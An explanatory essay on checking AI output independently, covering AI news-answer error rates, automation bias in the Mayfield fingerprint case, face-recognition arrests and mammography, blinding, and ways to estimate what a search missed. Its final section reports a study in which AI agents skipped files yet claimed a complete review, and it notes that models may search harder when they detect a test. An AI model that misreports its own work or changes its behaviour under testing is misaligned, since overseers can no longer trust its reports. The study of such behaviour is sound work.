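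In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that contained invented quotations attributed to a programmer, Scott Shambaugh. The reporter said he had used AI tools to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog and had ended up with paraphrases, which the site printed as Shambaugh's own words. The blog post was public, so anyone at the site could have checked the quotations against it.

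Other checks, such as AI detectors, test who wrote a text rather than whether its claims are true. In 2025 Wired concluded that an article about couples who married inside video games was fabricated, and removed it. The magazine had earlier run the text through two detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a person. Even a correct rating would not have shown that the couples existed, but a phone call to one of them could have.

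A chatbot may confirm its own false answer, as happened in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A New York lawyer had submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. The opposing lawyers looked and couldn't find it. A different chatbot might have given a better answer, but models share too many errors for one model's agreement with another to count as an independent check.

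Seward tells Times staff that the paper would never attribute an error to AI, according to Digiday's *Inside The New York Times' AI newsroom strategy*. This at least means reporters can't blame AI if they skip the check and publish an error.

### How often AI answers about news are wrong

The largest test of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four AI assistants in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the organisers did not choose them to be difficult. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.

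271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. A problem counted as significant if, for example, it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

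| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the average considerably. The other three had significant problems in about 34% of answers, and all four had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18 to 22%.

The sourcing figure may be the most useful to a reporter, because it includes answers whose claims did not appear in the source they cited. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and changed the wording of a third.

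An AI's answer can also be false even when its source is real and matches it. Copilot's answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way and cited a BBC article from 2006. A reporter who only checked that the article existed and mentioned the trial would have accepted a claim that was almost 20 years out of date.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison fairer, but the graders still knew they were judging AI. However, project teams rechecked every significant problem to see whether the evidence supported it.

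The figures also date from when ChatGPT ran GPT-4o, so they are a poor guide to the error rates of the assistants people use in late 2026. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, though the comparison is rough. The first round used paid versions of some assistants, which probably understates the improvement, while the second had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which probably overstates it.

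EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cites the 2025 results.

A smaller test in 2026 was more favourable to AI. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries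 above search results did worse. The test covered known falsehoods, many of which fact-checkers may already have debunked online, so it doesn't show how well chatbots handle a claim that nobody has examined.

### When many pages repeat one claim

A reporter who looks up an AI's claim online may find five pages that agree with it. If all five took the claim from the same place, they count as one source. In 2008, long before chatbots, an American student added to Wikipedia, as a joke, that the coati, a relative of the raccoon, was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of them as evidence for it.

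In a similar case from the broadcasters' study, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". The Radio-Canada journalist who graded the answer found that Trudeau had called the move stupid but had not used that phrase. Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the journalist thought ChatGPT had probably taken the phrase from them. Searching for the phrase would have led a reporter back to those outlets, so only a recording or transcript of the speech could show what Trudeau said.

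In another answer, Gemini took a claim about Elon Musk from Wikipedia, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and linked to a subscriber-only article in Le Monde. The claim appeared to have three layers of support, but an ordinary reader could not find out who had first made it.

Good secondary accounts can also introduce small errors. Seward told his audience that Aldhous had a model look for circles in pictures of flight paths, but Aldhous describes a program that used measurements such as turning rates. Anyone who wants to know how the search worked is therefore better off reading Aldhous's own account. For each page that seems to confirm a claim, a reporter can ask how its author knew, and trace the claim back to an eyewitness or a document made at the time.

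Readers seldom check sources. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). If a journalist publishes an AI's mistake, few readers are likely to discover it, and the article becomes another page that appears to confirm the mistake.

### True documents and incomplete counts

A document can be authentic and still give a false impression. Suppose a reporter has 200,000 leaked emails from a hospital group and asks a model to find cases where managers delayed safety repairs. The model finds 40, and the people who received the emails confirm that all 40 are real. The reporter can write that managers delayed 40 repairs. Whether they did so routinely depends on how many repairs there were. If there were 60, managers delayed two thirds of them, but if there were 12,000, they delayed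 one in 300.

Confirming more of the emails would not help, because the model was searching for delays and would return only those. The reporter needs the hospital's full repair records and the rest of each email conversation, which might show that a repair took place the next morning. Asking the hospital to respond is useful even if it has a reason to mislead, because it knows which documents would put the emails in context, and the reporter can then ask to see them.

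A published count also depends on what the satellite images show. The Times had no images of some parts of southern Gaza, and a 2,000-pound bomb may leave no crater, depending on the target, the fuse and the soil. *‘Not seen since Vietnam’*, by Qiblawi, Goodwin and colleagues, describes a separate count by CNN and the AI company Synthetaic, which found more than 500 craters over 12 metres wide in images from the first month of the war. The Times's count of 208 is compatible with this because it covered only southern Gaza, over six weeks, while CNN's covered all of Gaza.

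Some subjects also keep themselves out of the data. In 2014 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) asked the FAA to remove 95 of its aircraft from the feed that supplies tracking websites such as Flightradar24. In an earlier story based on the same flight records, BuzzFeed News said that about two dozen FBI planes and more than 130 Homeland Security aircraft never appeared in them. A classifier using those records could not have flagged the missing planes. Aldhous found DEA planes over many cities on another website, ADS-B Exchange, which collects aircraft signals from volunteers' antennas and does not remove the planes on the government's list.

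Reporters often deal with missing data by writing "at least". The Times wrote that Israel had used the bombs at least 200 times in the south, which is reasonable because people had examined every crater in the count. The phrase is less justified when a model has produced the total. Seward describes how the news organisations Grist and the Texas Observer compared about 6,000 oil wells that state authorities listed as abandoned with tens of thousands of similar ones. They concluded that Texas had at least 12,000 more abandoned wells than its records showed. There were too many wells to visit, so some of the 12,000 may not be abandoned, and the true number could be lower or higher.

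## What happens when the checker has already seen the AI's answer?

The reporters who reviewed 1,600 possible bomb craters in Gaza knew that software had marked every one. Seeing the AI's answer can change a person's judgement of something unclear, such as a dark patch in a satellite image. It makes no difference to many other checks, such as running a program to see whether it crashes.

When a checker has already seen the AI's answer, the check is no longer independent, because the checker's errors now depend on the AI's errors. One reason is anchoring, the pull of an answer already seen. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. A person who knows the AI's answer tends to look for features that support it and to interpret unclear features to fit it. They stop once they have found enough support, even if another ten minutes would have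 turned up a contradiction. This can happen to careful, honest people, even if they use the same microscope and follow the same rules as before.

### The fingerprint from Madrid

The best documented example predates today's AI. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations and sent photographs of fingerprints from the bag to other countries. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how the FBI matched one of the fingerprints to the wrong man.

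An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features on the print, places where a ridge ended or split in two. A computer then searched databases covering more than 47 million people for similar arrangements and listed 20 candidates from the criminal file. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file because of an arrest as a teenager on a charge that was later dropped. Green decided that the print was Mayfield's and, as was normal at the FBI, didn't compare it with the rest of the list.

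The FBI required a second examiner to verify every match. John Massey, who had 35 years' experience, knew that Green had declared a match, and he agreed with it. The head of the unit, Michael Wieners, also agreed, although the upper left part of the print looked nothing like Mayfield's finger. Green explained that part as a separate touch, perhaps by someone else. Two other colleagues looked informally and noticed differences too, but neither had time for a full examination.

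The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. On 13 April it learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and found no match. Two days later, FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident" in their match, without asking the Spanish for their reasons. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day. The FBI withdrew its match and apologised.

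Investigators can rarely reconstruct how an examiner's reading of a print changed, but here they could because the computer search used seven marks that Green had recorded before he saw Mayfield's fingerprint. After seeing it, he changed five of them. He reclassified four, from ridge endings to splits or the reverse, and moved the fifth by one ridge. Every change made the print look more like Mayfield's. The Inspector General compared the marks with Daoud's fingerprint and found that four of the five had been correct before Green changed them.

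Green also found new features. He eventually listed 15 points on which the print agreed with Mayfield's finger, and five of them match nothing on Daoud's. The examiners also relied on even smaller details, such as a pair of dots that Wieners found very persuasive. The dots appeared in one set of Mayfield's prints but not in another impression of the same finger taken the same day.

When the FBI examiners made the match, they didn't know that Mayfield was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. They had also learned this by the time the Spanish laboratory disagreed. Wieners admitted that they might have rechecked the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the harmless repairman in a well-known washing machine advertisement.

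### Lookalikes and agreeable verifiers

Two things went wrong in this case, and they need different remedies. The first was that the computer found a fingerprint extraordinarily similar to the right one. Ten of the features that Green matched to Mayfield appeared on both men's fingers, in much the same arrangement.

Such a resemblance is very unlikely when the police found the suspect in some other way, but much less surprising when the suspect came from a huge search. Suppose one in 100 million fingers is similar enough to a blurred print to fool a good examiner. The chance that a single suspect has such a finger among his ten is 1 in 10 million. Databases of 47 million people contain about 470 million fingers, so they would include four or five lookalikes, and the program would put them near the top of its list because it looks for the closest prints. Daoud's prints weren't in the FBI's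 databases, so every candidate on the list was wrong.

An examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about false matches told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 false matches. All but one began with a computer search. We can't tell how much riskier computer searches are without knowing how many correct matches also began with one, but the figure is consistent with the arithmetic.

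The other problem was that the people who checked Green's match knew he had found one. Some members of an international panel of fingerprint experts, which the FBI invited to review the case, said this knowledge had "tainted" the verification. The Inspector General didn't find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey refused an interview and had not been required to write down his reasoning. Moses also made the same mistake, although he had no FBI colleagues to please.

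The argument about Moses is weaker than it looks, because being independent of an organisation doesn't protect a checker from being influenced by an answer they have already seen. Moses was free of pressure from colleagues, but he knew the FBI's answer. He later said that after finding eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

More general evidence suggests that the FBI's verifiers rarely caught errors. Wieners had headed the unit since 2001 and had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. Perhaps the first examiners were almost always right, but the verification may also have been a weak test.

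Blind verifiers might have made the same mistake, since the ten similarities were real. The Spanish examiners knew the FBI's answer and still rejected it. We therefore can't tell from this case how much each problem contributed.

### Photo line-ups after a face search

Police who use face recognition have the same two problems. They submit a picture, often from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces from a large collection of photographs. An officer then chooses one. Garvie (2023) compares this to an eyewitness choosing from an array of photos, where similar errors can occur.

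When software selects a suspect for looking like the culprit, detectives often try to confirm the choice by showing a witness a line-up of the suspect and several fillers, who are people known to be innocent. But this traditional check also tests whether the suspect looks like the culprit, so it is not independent of the software's selection.

Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time. In a fair line-up, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time. If police thought beforehand that the suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty, a pick raises that probability to 88%. Now suppose an innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit and the other people in the line-up don't, so the witness picks the innocent suspect 50% of the time. A pick then raises the probability of guilt only to 58%.

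According to the ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties organisation, this happened in the cases of Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. In each case the police obtained a warrant using a false match and a line-up of the matched person and five fillers. The person who picked out Williams had not seen the theft. She worked for a security contractor and had watched the surveillance video that supplied the picture for the search.

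Hiding the software's choice of photo from these witnesses did not protect against mistakes, because they were reacting to a resemblance that the search had selected. Blinding the checker prevents anchoring on the AI's answer, but the search can still present a lookalike.

The detectives knew the software's answer, and some overlooked evidence against it. Police arrested Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours. The surveillance footage showed a woman who was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026).

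Facial recognition software reported a "93 percent match" between Robert Dillon and a man who had tried to lure a child at a Florida restaurant, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025). Dillon lived about 300 miles away. Such a score measures how similar two pictures are, not how likely it is that they show the same person, and in a large database several strangers may score as high. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon from a line-up. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the police had no other evidence when they applied for the warrant, and that licence plate records showed no sign of Dillon's car near the scene.

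The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* gives a higher total and attributes at least seven of them to tainted line-ups. Both counts include only public cases, and nobody has published the number of searches, so the error rate is unknown.

Detroit's police leadership defended the software after Woodruff sued. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* says they blamed a detective's handling of the line-up. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the department agreed not to arrest people based on a face recognition match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Officers now need other evidence connecting the person to the crime, such as a phone's location. This is a better remedy than a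 more careful line-up because such evidence doesn't depend on what anyone looks like.

### Experiments on fingerprints and faces

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested whether context can change a fingerprint examiner's verdict. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, but told the examiner it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three examiners now said the prints didn't match, one said there was too little information to decide, and only one stood by the original verdict.

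The design was clever because the examiners judged the same prints both times. But five people is a tiny sample, and telling an examiner that a match is a notorious mistake is an extremely strong hint.

In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton used more ordinary hints, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of fingerprints that they had judged before. They changed 4 of 24 verdicts when given a hint and 2 of 24 without one. The difference could easily be chance, and the two changes without a hint show that examiners sometimes contradict their own earlier verdicts.

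In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage of the ACE-V Methodology*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) told some participants what an earlier examiner had supposedly concluded. Novices tended to follow wrong conclusions. Professionals who were told a conclusion became more cautious, making fewer definite judgements and fewer errors than professionals who weren't. But they knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them suspicious.

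Seeing a machine's answer seems to change how much resemblance people require before they call two faces a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, volunteers compared pairs of faces, some of which were labelled as matching or different. The labels shifted the point at which people were willing to answer "match" by a full step on the answer scale, but didn't affect how well they could tell matching pairs from different ones. When the AI has labelled a pair as matching, a checker who shifts this way accepts more true matches but also more false ones.

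Stewart and Kukucka simulated a police search in which 149 participants compared a culprit's face with three candidates, none of whom was the culprit. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score. Participants tended to think the candidate with the high score looked most like the culprit. The score had changed how similar the faces seemed, so asking participants to ignore it and trust their eyes would have helped little.

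People can also fail to correct an AI's errors that they would easily spot alone. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave participants the decisions of a simulated face recognition system. Participants often let the system's errors stand on pairs of faces that people working alone judged correctly more than 89% of the time. They also overruled many of its correct decisions. People did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system alone.

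### Experiments with radiologists

The most quoted figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

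| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But both columns describe readings with a suggestion, so the difference between them combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the figures don't apply directly to a hospital.

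In a study published in July 2026, ten readers judged 60 mammography cases first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Taib, Partridge and colleagues report in *Automation bias in action* that the readers worked for Britain's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience.

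Fourteen of the cases contained cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. The lack of a mark is also an answer from the AI, and it seems to have reassured readers. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze settled on fewer places per second and for less time, but these differences were only about 4 to 6%, so they probably explain little of the drop.

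When the AI had wrongly marked healthy tissue, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% without the AI. The AI's marks came with scores, and in one healthy case the highest was only 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked that case without the AI, and two did so with it. A low score may have reassured readers even though the mark was a false alarm.

This was a pilot with ten readers, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more than a clinic would tolerate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than without it. They also looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. That saves effort if the AI has marked the right places, but it is a poor way to find anything the AI missed.

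*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four that found none all used experts on tasks like those in their jobs. Five of the other nine used online workers, who had little reason to examine each case closely. The bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it in experts on realistic tasks.

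The mammography results show that expertise isn't a complete defence, but the effort needed to correct the AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A form that requires one click to accept an answer but a written paragraph to reject it therefore biases checkers towards accepting.

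An audit that looks only at people's unaided choices can also miss this bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), people choosing job candidates picked White and non-White applicants at similar rates when they worked alone. When an AI's recommendations favoured one group, their choices closely followed those recommendations.

### Judging first

The simplest remedy is to have the checker record a verdict before seeing the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's decision and a map of the image areas it was based on, and could change their minds. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

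On these figures, seeing the AI's answer improves average accuracy as long as the AI is right on more than about 26% of the X-rays, or 42% for students. But people still gave up some correct answers they had already committed to. Only the first verdict is an independent check, so whoever runs the check needs to keep it along with the final one.

A drawback of judging a case before seeing the AI's answer is that it seems to anchor people to their own view. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who had to give a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. If the checker and the AI disagree, it is therefore better to give the case to someone who has seen neither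 answer.

The FBI now requires something similar. Examiners must finish and record their analysis of a crime scene print before they look at any suspect's print. If they notice a feature later, they mark it on a second photograph, so the original analysis stays intact. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes these requirements. Under these rules, anyone who opened the file could have seen Green's five changes.

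### Revealing the rest in stages

Some information is useless to an examiner at the start but necessary later. Dror and others therefore recommend linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner starts with the unclear evidence alone and receives other information step by step. A fingerprint examiner would first see the crime scene print, along with anything that affects its appearance, such as the surface it was on, and then the suspect's print. The examiner never needs to know about a confession or the suspect's religion, because neither affects whether the prints match.

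The evidence for this is mostly indirect. It includes the experiments on context and the fact that Green's original marks were more accurate than his revised ones. Showing that the full procedure reduces errors in real casework is harder, because laboratories rarely learn the truth about their cases. The procedure requires little, though, beyond having someone else manage the file and decide what to release.

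A buyer judging a suspect invoice could work the same way. The buyer would first read the invoice without the AI's note and say whether anything looked odd, then see the supplier's earlier invoices, and only then learn that the AI had objected to the bank account.

### Decoys and shuffled lists

A verifier who receives only matches can guess the answer without being told. After the Mayfield case, reviewers proposed adding decoys, pairs of prints that look similar but come from different people, so that a verifier could never assume a match. The FBI tried to make some and found it difficult and slow.

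It chose a cheaper method. When a case depends on a single conclusion, a second examiner from another team now checks it without knowing the first verdict. This applies to exclusions and inconclusive results as well as matches, so ordinary cases serve as decoys. A supervisor picks the verifier, who gets clean photographs instead of a screen image from the computer search. Examiners told the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the first verdict. They had all been involved in at least a few disagreements, which had been extremely rare before. This doesn't prove that they make fewer errors, but it suggests that verifiers have begun to examine the evidence for themselves.

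Decoys also let a laboratory measure how often its examiners accept false matches. The Houston Forensic Science Center does this with invented cases that its examiners can't tell from real ones. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports that the center's examiners made no false matches on the 376 prints tested this way over about two and a half years.

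The decoys have to be as convincing as the search's real mistakes, or the checkers will look better than they are. One of the Inspector General's consultants worried that such close lookalikes would be hard to find, but the search itself could supply them. If a laboratory takes a print from a known person and searches a database that doesn't include that person, every candidate is wrong and the top ones are the most confusing available. Developers can also save an AI's rejected bug reports and mix a few in with the new ones.

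Hiding each candidate's search rank from the checker also helps. In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) inserted 3,680 lists of candidates into the normal work of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the true match. Examiners missed the true match more often when it was far down the list. They also made more false matches near the top, even when the true match was further down.

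Shuffling the list and removing the scores takes almost no effort, and the laboratories that tested Claude's proteins received them this way. But if a checker has time for only 5 of 20 candidates, shuffling all 20 would prevent the checker from using the ranking to choose which to test. Someone else can use the ranking to choose the five and then shuffle those.

### Does hiding the AI's reasons waste information?

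One objection to blinding is that the checker may miss something the AI noticed. A maintainer told only that "there is a flaw in this program" has little to work with, and a radiologist might overlook a faint shadow that the AI found.

Many checks don't require hiding the AI's answer or reasons. If the verdict comes from a crash, a proof checker or a supplier's own records, the AI's reasons can help people find the right test without affecting its result, so a maintainer investigating a reported crash should get the whole report. Blinding is useful when a person has to interpret something ambiguous, but only until they have recorded a first verdict. They can then read the AI's reasons and change their mind, as long as they write down what changed it.

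Showing checkers the AI's reasons earlier doesn't reliably protect them from bad advice, because a fluent argument can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

The objection is stronger when the only aim is the best decision on each case. If a clinic finds that its radiologists detect more cancers when they see the AI's marks from the start, as radiologists did in the 2025 study, it has good reason to show them the marks. But it shouldn't describe the result as two independent opinions.

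Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If the sensitivities from the 2026 pilot held, a reader who hadn't seen the AI's output would catch about 7 of those 10, and a reader who had seen it would catch about 4. The clinic could have the reader judge each case before seeing the AI's output, then call back every woman flagged by either the reader or the AI. That would leave about 3 cancers undetected instead of 6, but more healthy women would be called back.

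## What does checking the reported findings miss?

Most independent checks start from the AI's list of findings, so they measure the search's precision but not its recall. When a finance department phones about flagged invoices, for example, it doesn't learn about the ones the AI missed. A radiologist who reads a whole mammogram, however, can find a cancer that the AI left unmarked.

Every item on a list can therefore be true while the list as a whole is misleading. Suppose all 30 confirmed forgeries named foreign suppliers. The manager might tighten the rules for foreign payments and stop worrying about domestic ones, when the AI was just bad at recognising domestic forgeries.

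### Why gaps are hard to notice

A missing entry is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong one because it isn't on the page. The reviewer has to think of it, which was the AI's job. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested this by having language models review answer lists. The models caught planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. After adjusting for objections the models also raised to error-free lists, the researchers found detection rates of about 30% for wrong entries and 9% for omissions, and the 9% could be due to chance.

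Models also leave items out of very simple lists. Chen and colleagues showed them 15 English words and asked for every word that fitted a rule, such as containing a double letter. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect list. The largest model scored 0.48 when it wrote out the list and 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time. When asked for a short program that applied the rule, the models scored about 0.99.

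Most of these were older models that had to answer without reasoning first, and GPT-5.1 nearly closed the gap once it could reason. But it did not improve at writing software tests, where no simple rule defines a correct answer.

It therefore seems better to ask an AI for a verdict on every invoice than for a list of suspicious ones. The AI then writes "no" for each invoice it would have left off the list, and people can check a sample of those invoices.

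### Sampling the discards

Lawyers have a standard way to check for relevant documents that a search missed. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document it holds, and software helps to pick these out of hundreds of thousands. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the documents that the software rejected. *Evaluate Classifier*, a manual from the software company Reveal, defines the elusion rate as the share of this sample that turns out to be relevant.

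Suppose a search found 800 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discards, chosen at random, and find 3 relevant ones:

elusion rate = 3 / 1,500 = 0.2%

relevant documents missed ≈ 0.2% × 100,000 = 200

recall ≈ 800 / (800 + 200) = 80%

Three documents are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the number of relevant documents missed runs from about 40 to 580, so recall could be anywhere from 58% to 95%. Even if the sample had contained no relevant documents, the lawyers could have said with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 200 remained.

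The recall interval is narrower when the search has found more. *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes a case with 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. It puts recall at 83% to 99%. The sample is smaller than 1,500, but the figures imply that the search had found about 4,000 documents, so missing a few hundred lowers recall less.

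A search can also have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. If the search had found only 50 relevant documents, the same rate of 0.2% would still mean it had missed about 200, and recall would be 20%.

The calculation assumes that people classified the documents correctly. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* warns that sampling only the discards can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents people have already reviewed. Suppose 50 of the 800 documents marked relevant were not, and reviewers had wrongly rejected another 150 that were relevant. Recall would then be 750 out of 1,100, or 68%.

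Anchoring can affect the test too. A lawyer who knows that the software discarded every document in the pile expects to find nothing relevant, and overlooking one of the three relevant documents would raise the estimate from 80% to 86%. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) proposes mixing blind assessments into the review, so that the people judging relevance don't know how the software classified each document.

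Many legal searches run in rounds, with the software learning from each batch that people read. Stopping when a batch contains almost nothing relevant can miss relevant documents, because the software may only have run out of documents that resemble those already found. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that most rules for when to stop had no valid statistical guarantee, and used random samples to derive rules that have one.

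Sampling works least well when the missed items are rare. The finance department's 9,900 unflagged invoices still included ten forgeries. If the department checked a random sample of about 500 by phone, it would have roughly a 60% chance of finding none of them.

An average also may not show where the gaps are. An opinion article, *"We used AI for editing" is not enough*, argues that an AI literature search misses things in a pattern rather than at random. With a recall of 80%, the missing fifth might be spread evenly, or it might be all the documents written in Portuguese. The three documents in the sample are worth reading for what they have in common, although three can only suggest a pattern.

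### Comparing two searches

Another way to estimate what is missing is to search twice and see how much the results overlap. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose an AI finds 60 real flaws in a program and a separate team finds 40, of which 24 are on both lists. The AI found 24 of the team's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the flaws, there are 100 in total:

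total ≈ 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two lists contain 76 different flaws, so about 24 remain undiscovered. Chance alone could move the total by nearly 20 in either direction.

The formula assumes that the two searches are conditionally independent, but they usually aren't, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. The counts of 60, 40 and 24 could therefore come from a program with twice as many flaws as the formula estimates.

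| | Flaws | Found by AI | Found by team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 36 | 24 | about 22 |
| Hard | 160 | 24 | 16 | about 2 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

Here 124 flaws remain undiscovered instead of 24. Both searches found most of the easy flaws, so the overlap is large and makes the AI look more thorough than it is. Using two similar language models would probably overstate thoroughness even more. Separate searches can also overestimate the number of flaws, for example if the team deliberately looks where the AI didn't. But when the overlap comes from shared easy flaws, the estimate is a useful minimum.

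The method needs two searches of the same material. It doesn't work on Project Glasswing's tally of confirmed flaws, for example, unless somebody else has searched the same programs.

### Planting known items

The finance department could also write 20 false invoices itself, mix them in, and count how many the AI flags. If it flags 16, its recall on those 20 is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. This takes no phone calls, though someone has to make sure nobody pays the fakes.

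The result applies only to forgeries like the planted ones. Staff will imitate tricks they already know, so the test won't include new kinds of forgery, which they would most like to catch. Real past cases are more realistic, but a language model may have been trained on accounts of them. A model may also detect that it is being tested and search more thoroughly than usual.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked their planted defects more carefully than most. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, they asked 12 models to review collections of files in which they had planted defects, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Beforehand, they confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they had removed it. Each defect was therefore probably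 recognisable, even if a model missed it in the full task.

Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 2% of the time otherwise.

### "I have reviewed all the files"

Smyth and colleagues mainly studied whether the agents admitted what they had not read. They compared each final report with a record of what the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent read even one distinctive line of it, and all the files fitted into each model's working memory. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs.

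| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have covered everything | 53% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 28% |
| Admitted the gap | 20% |

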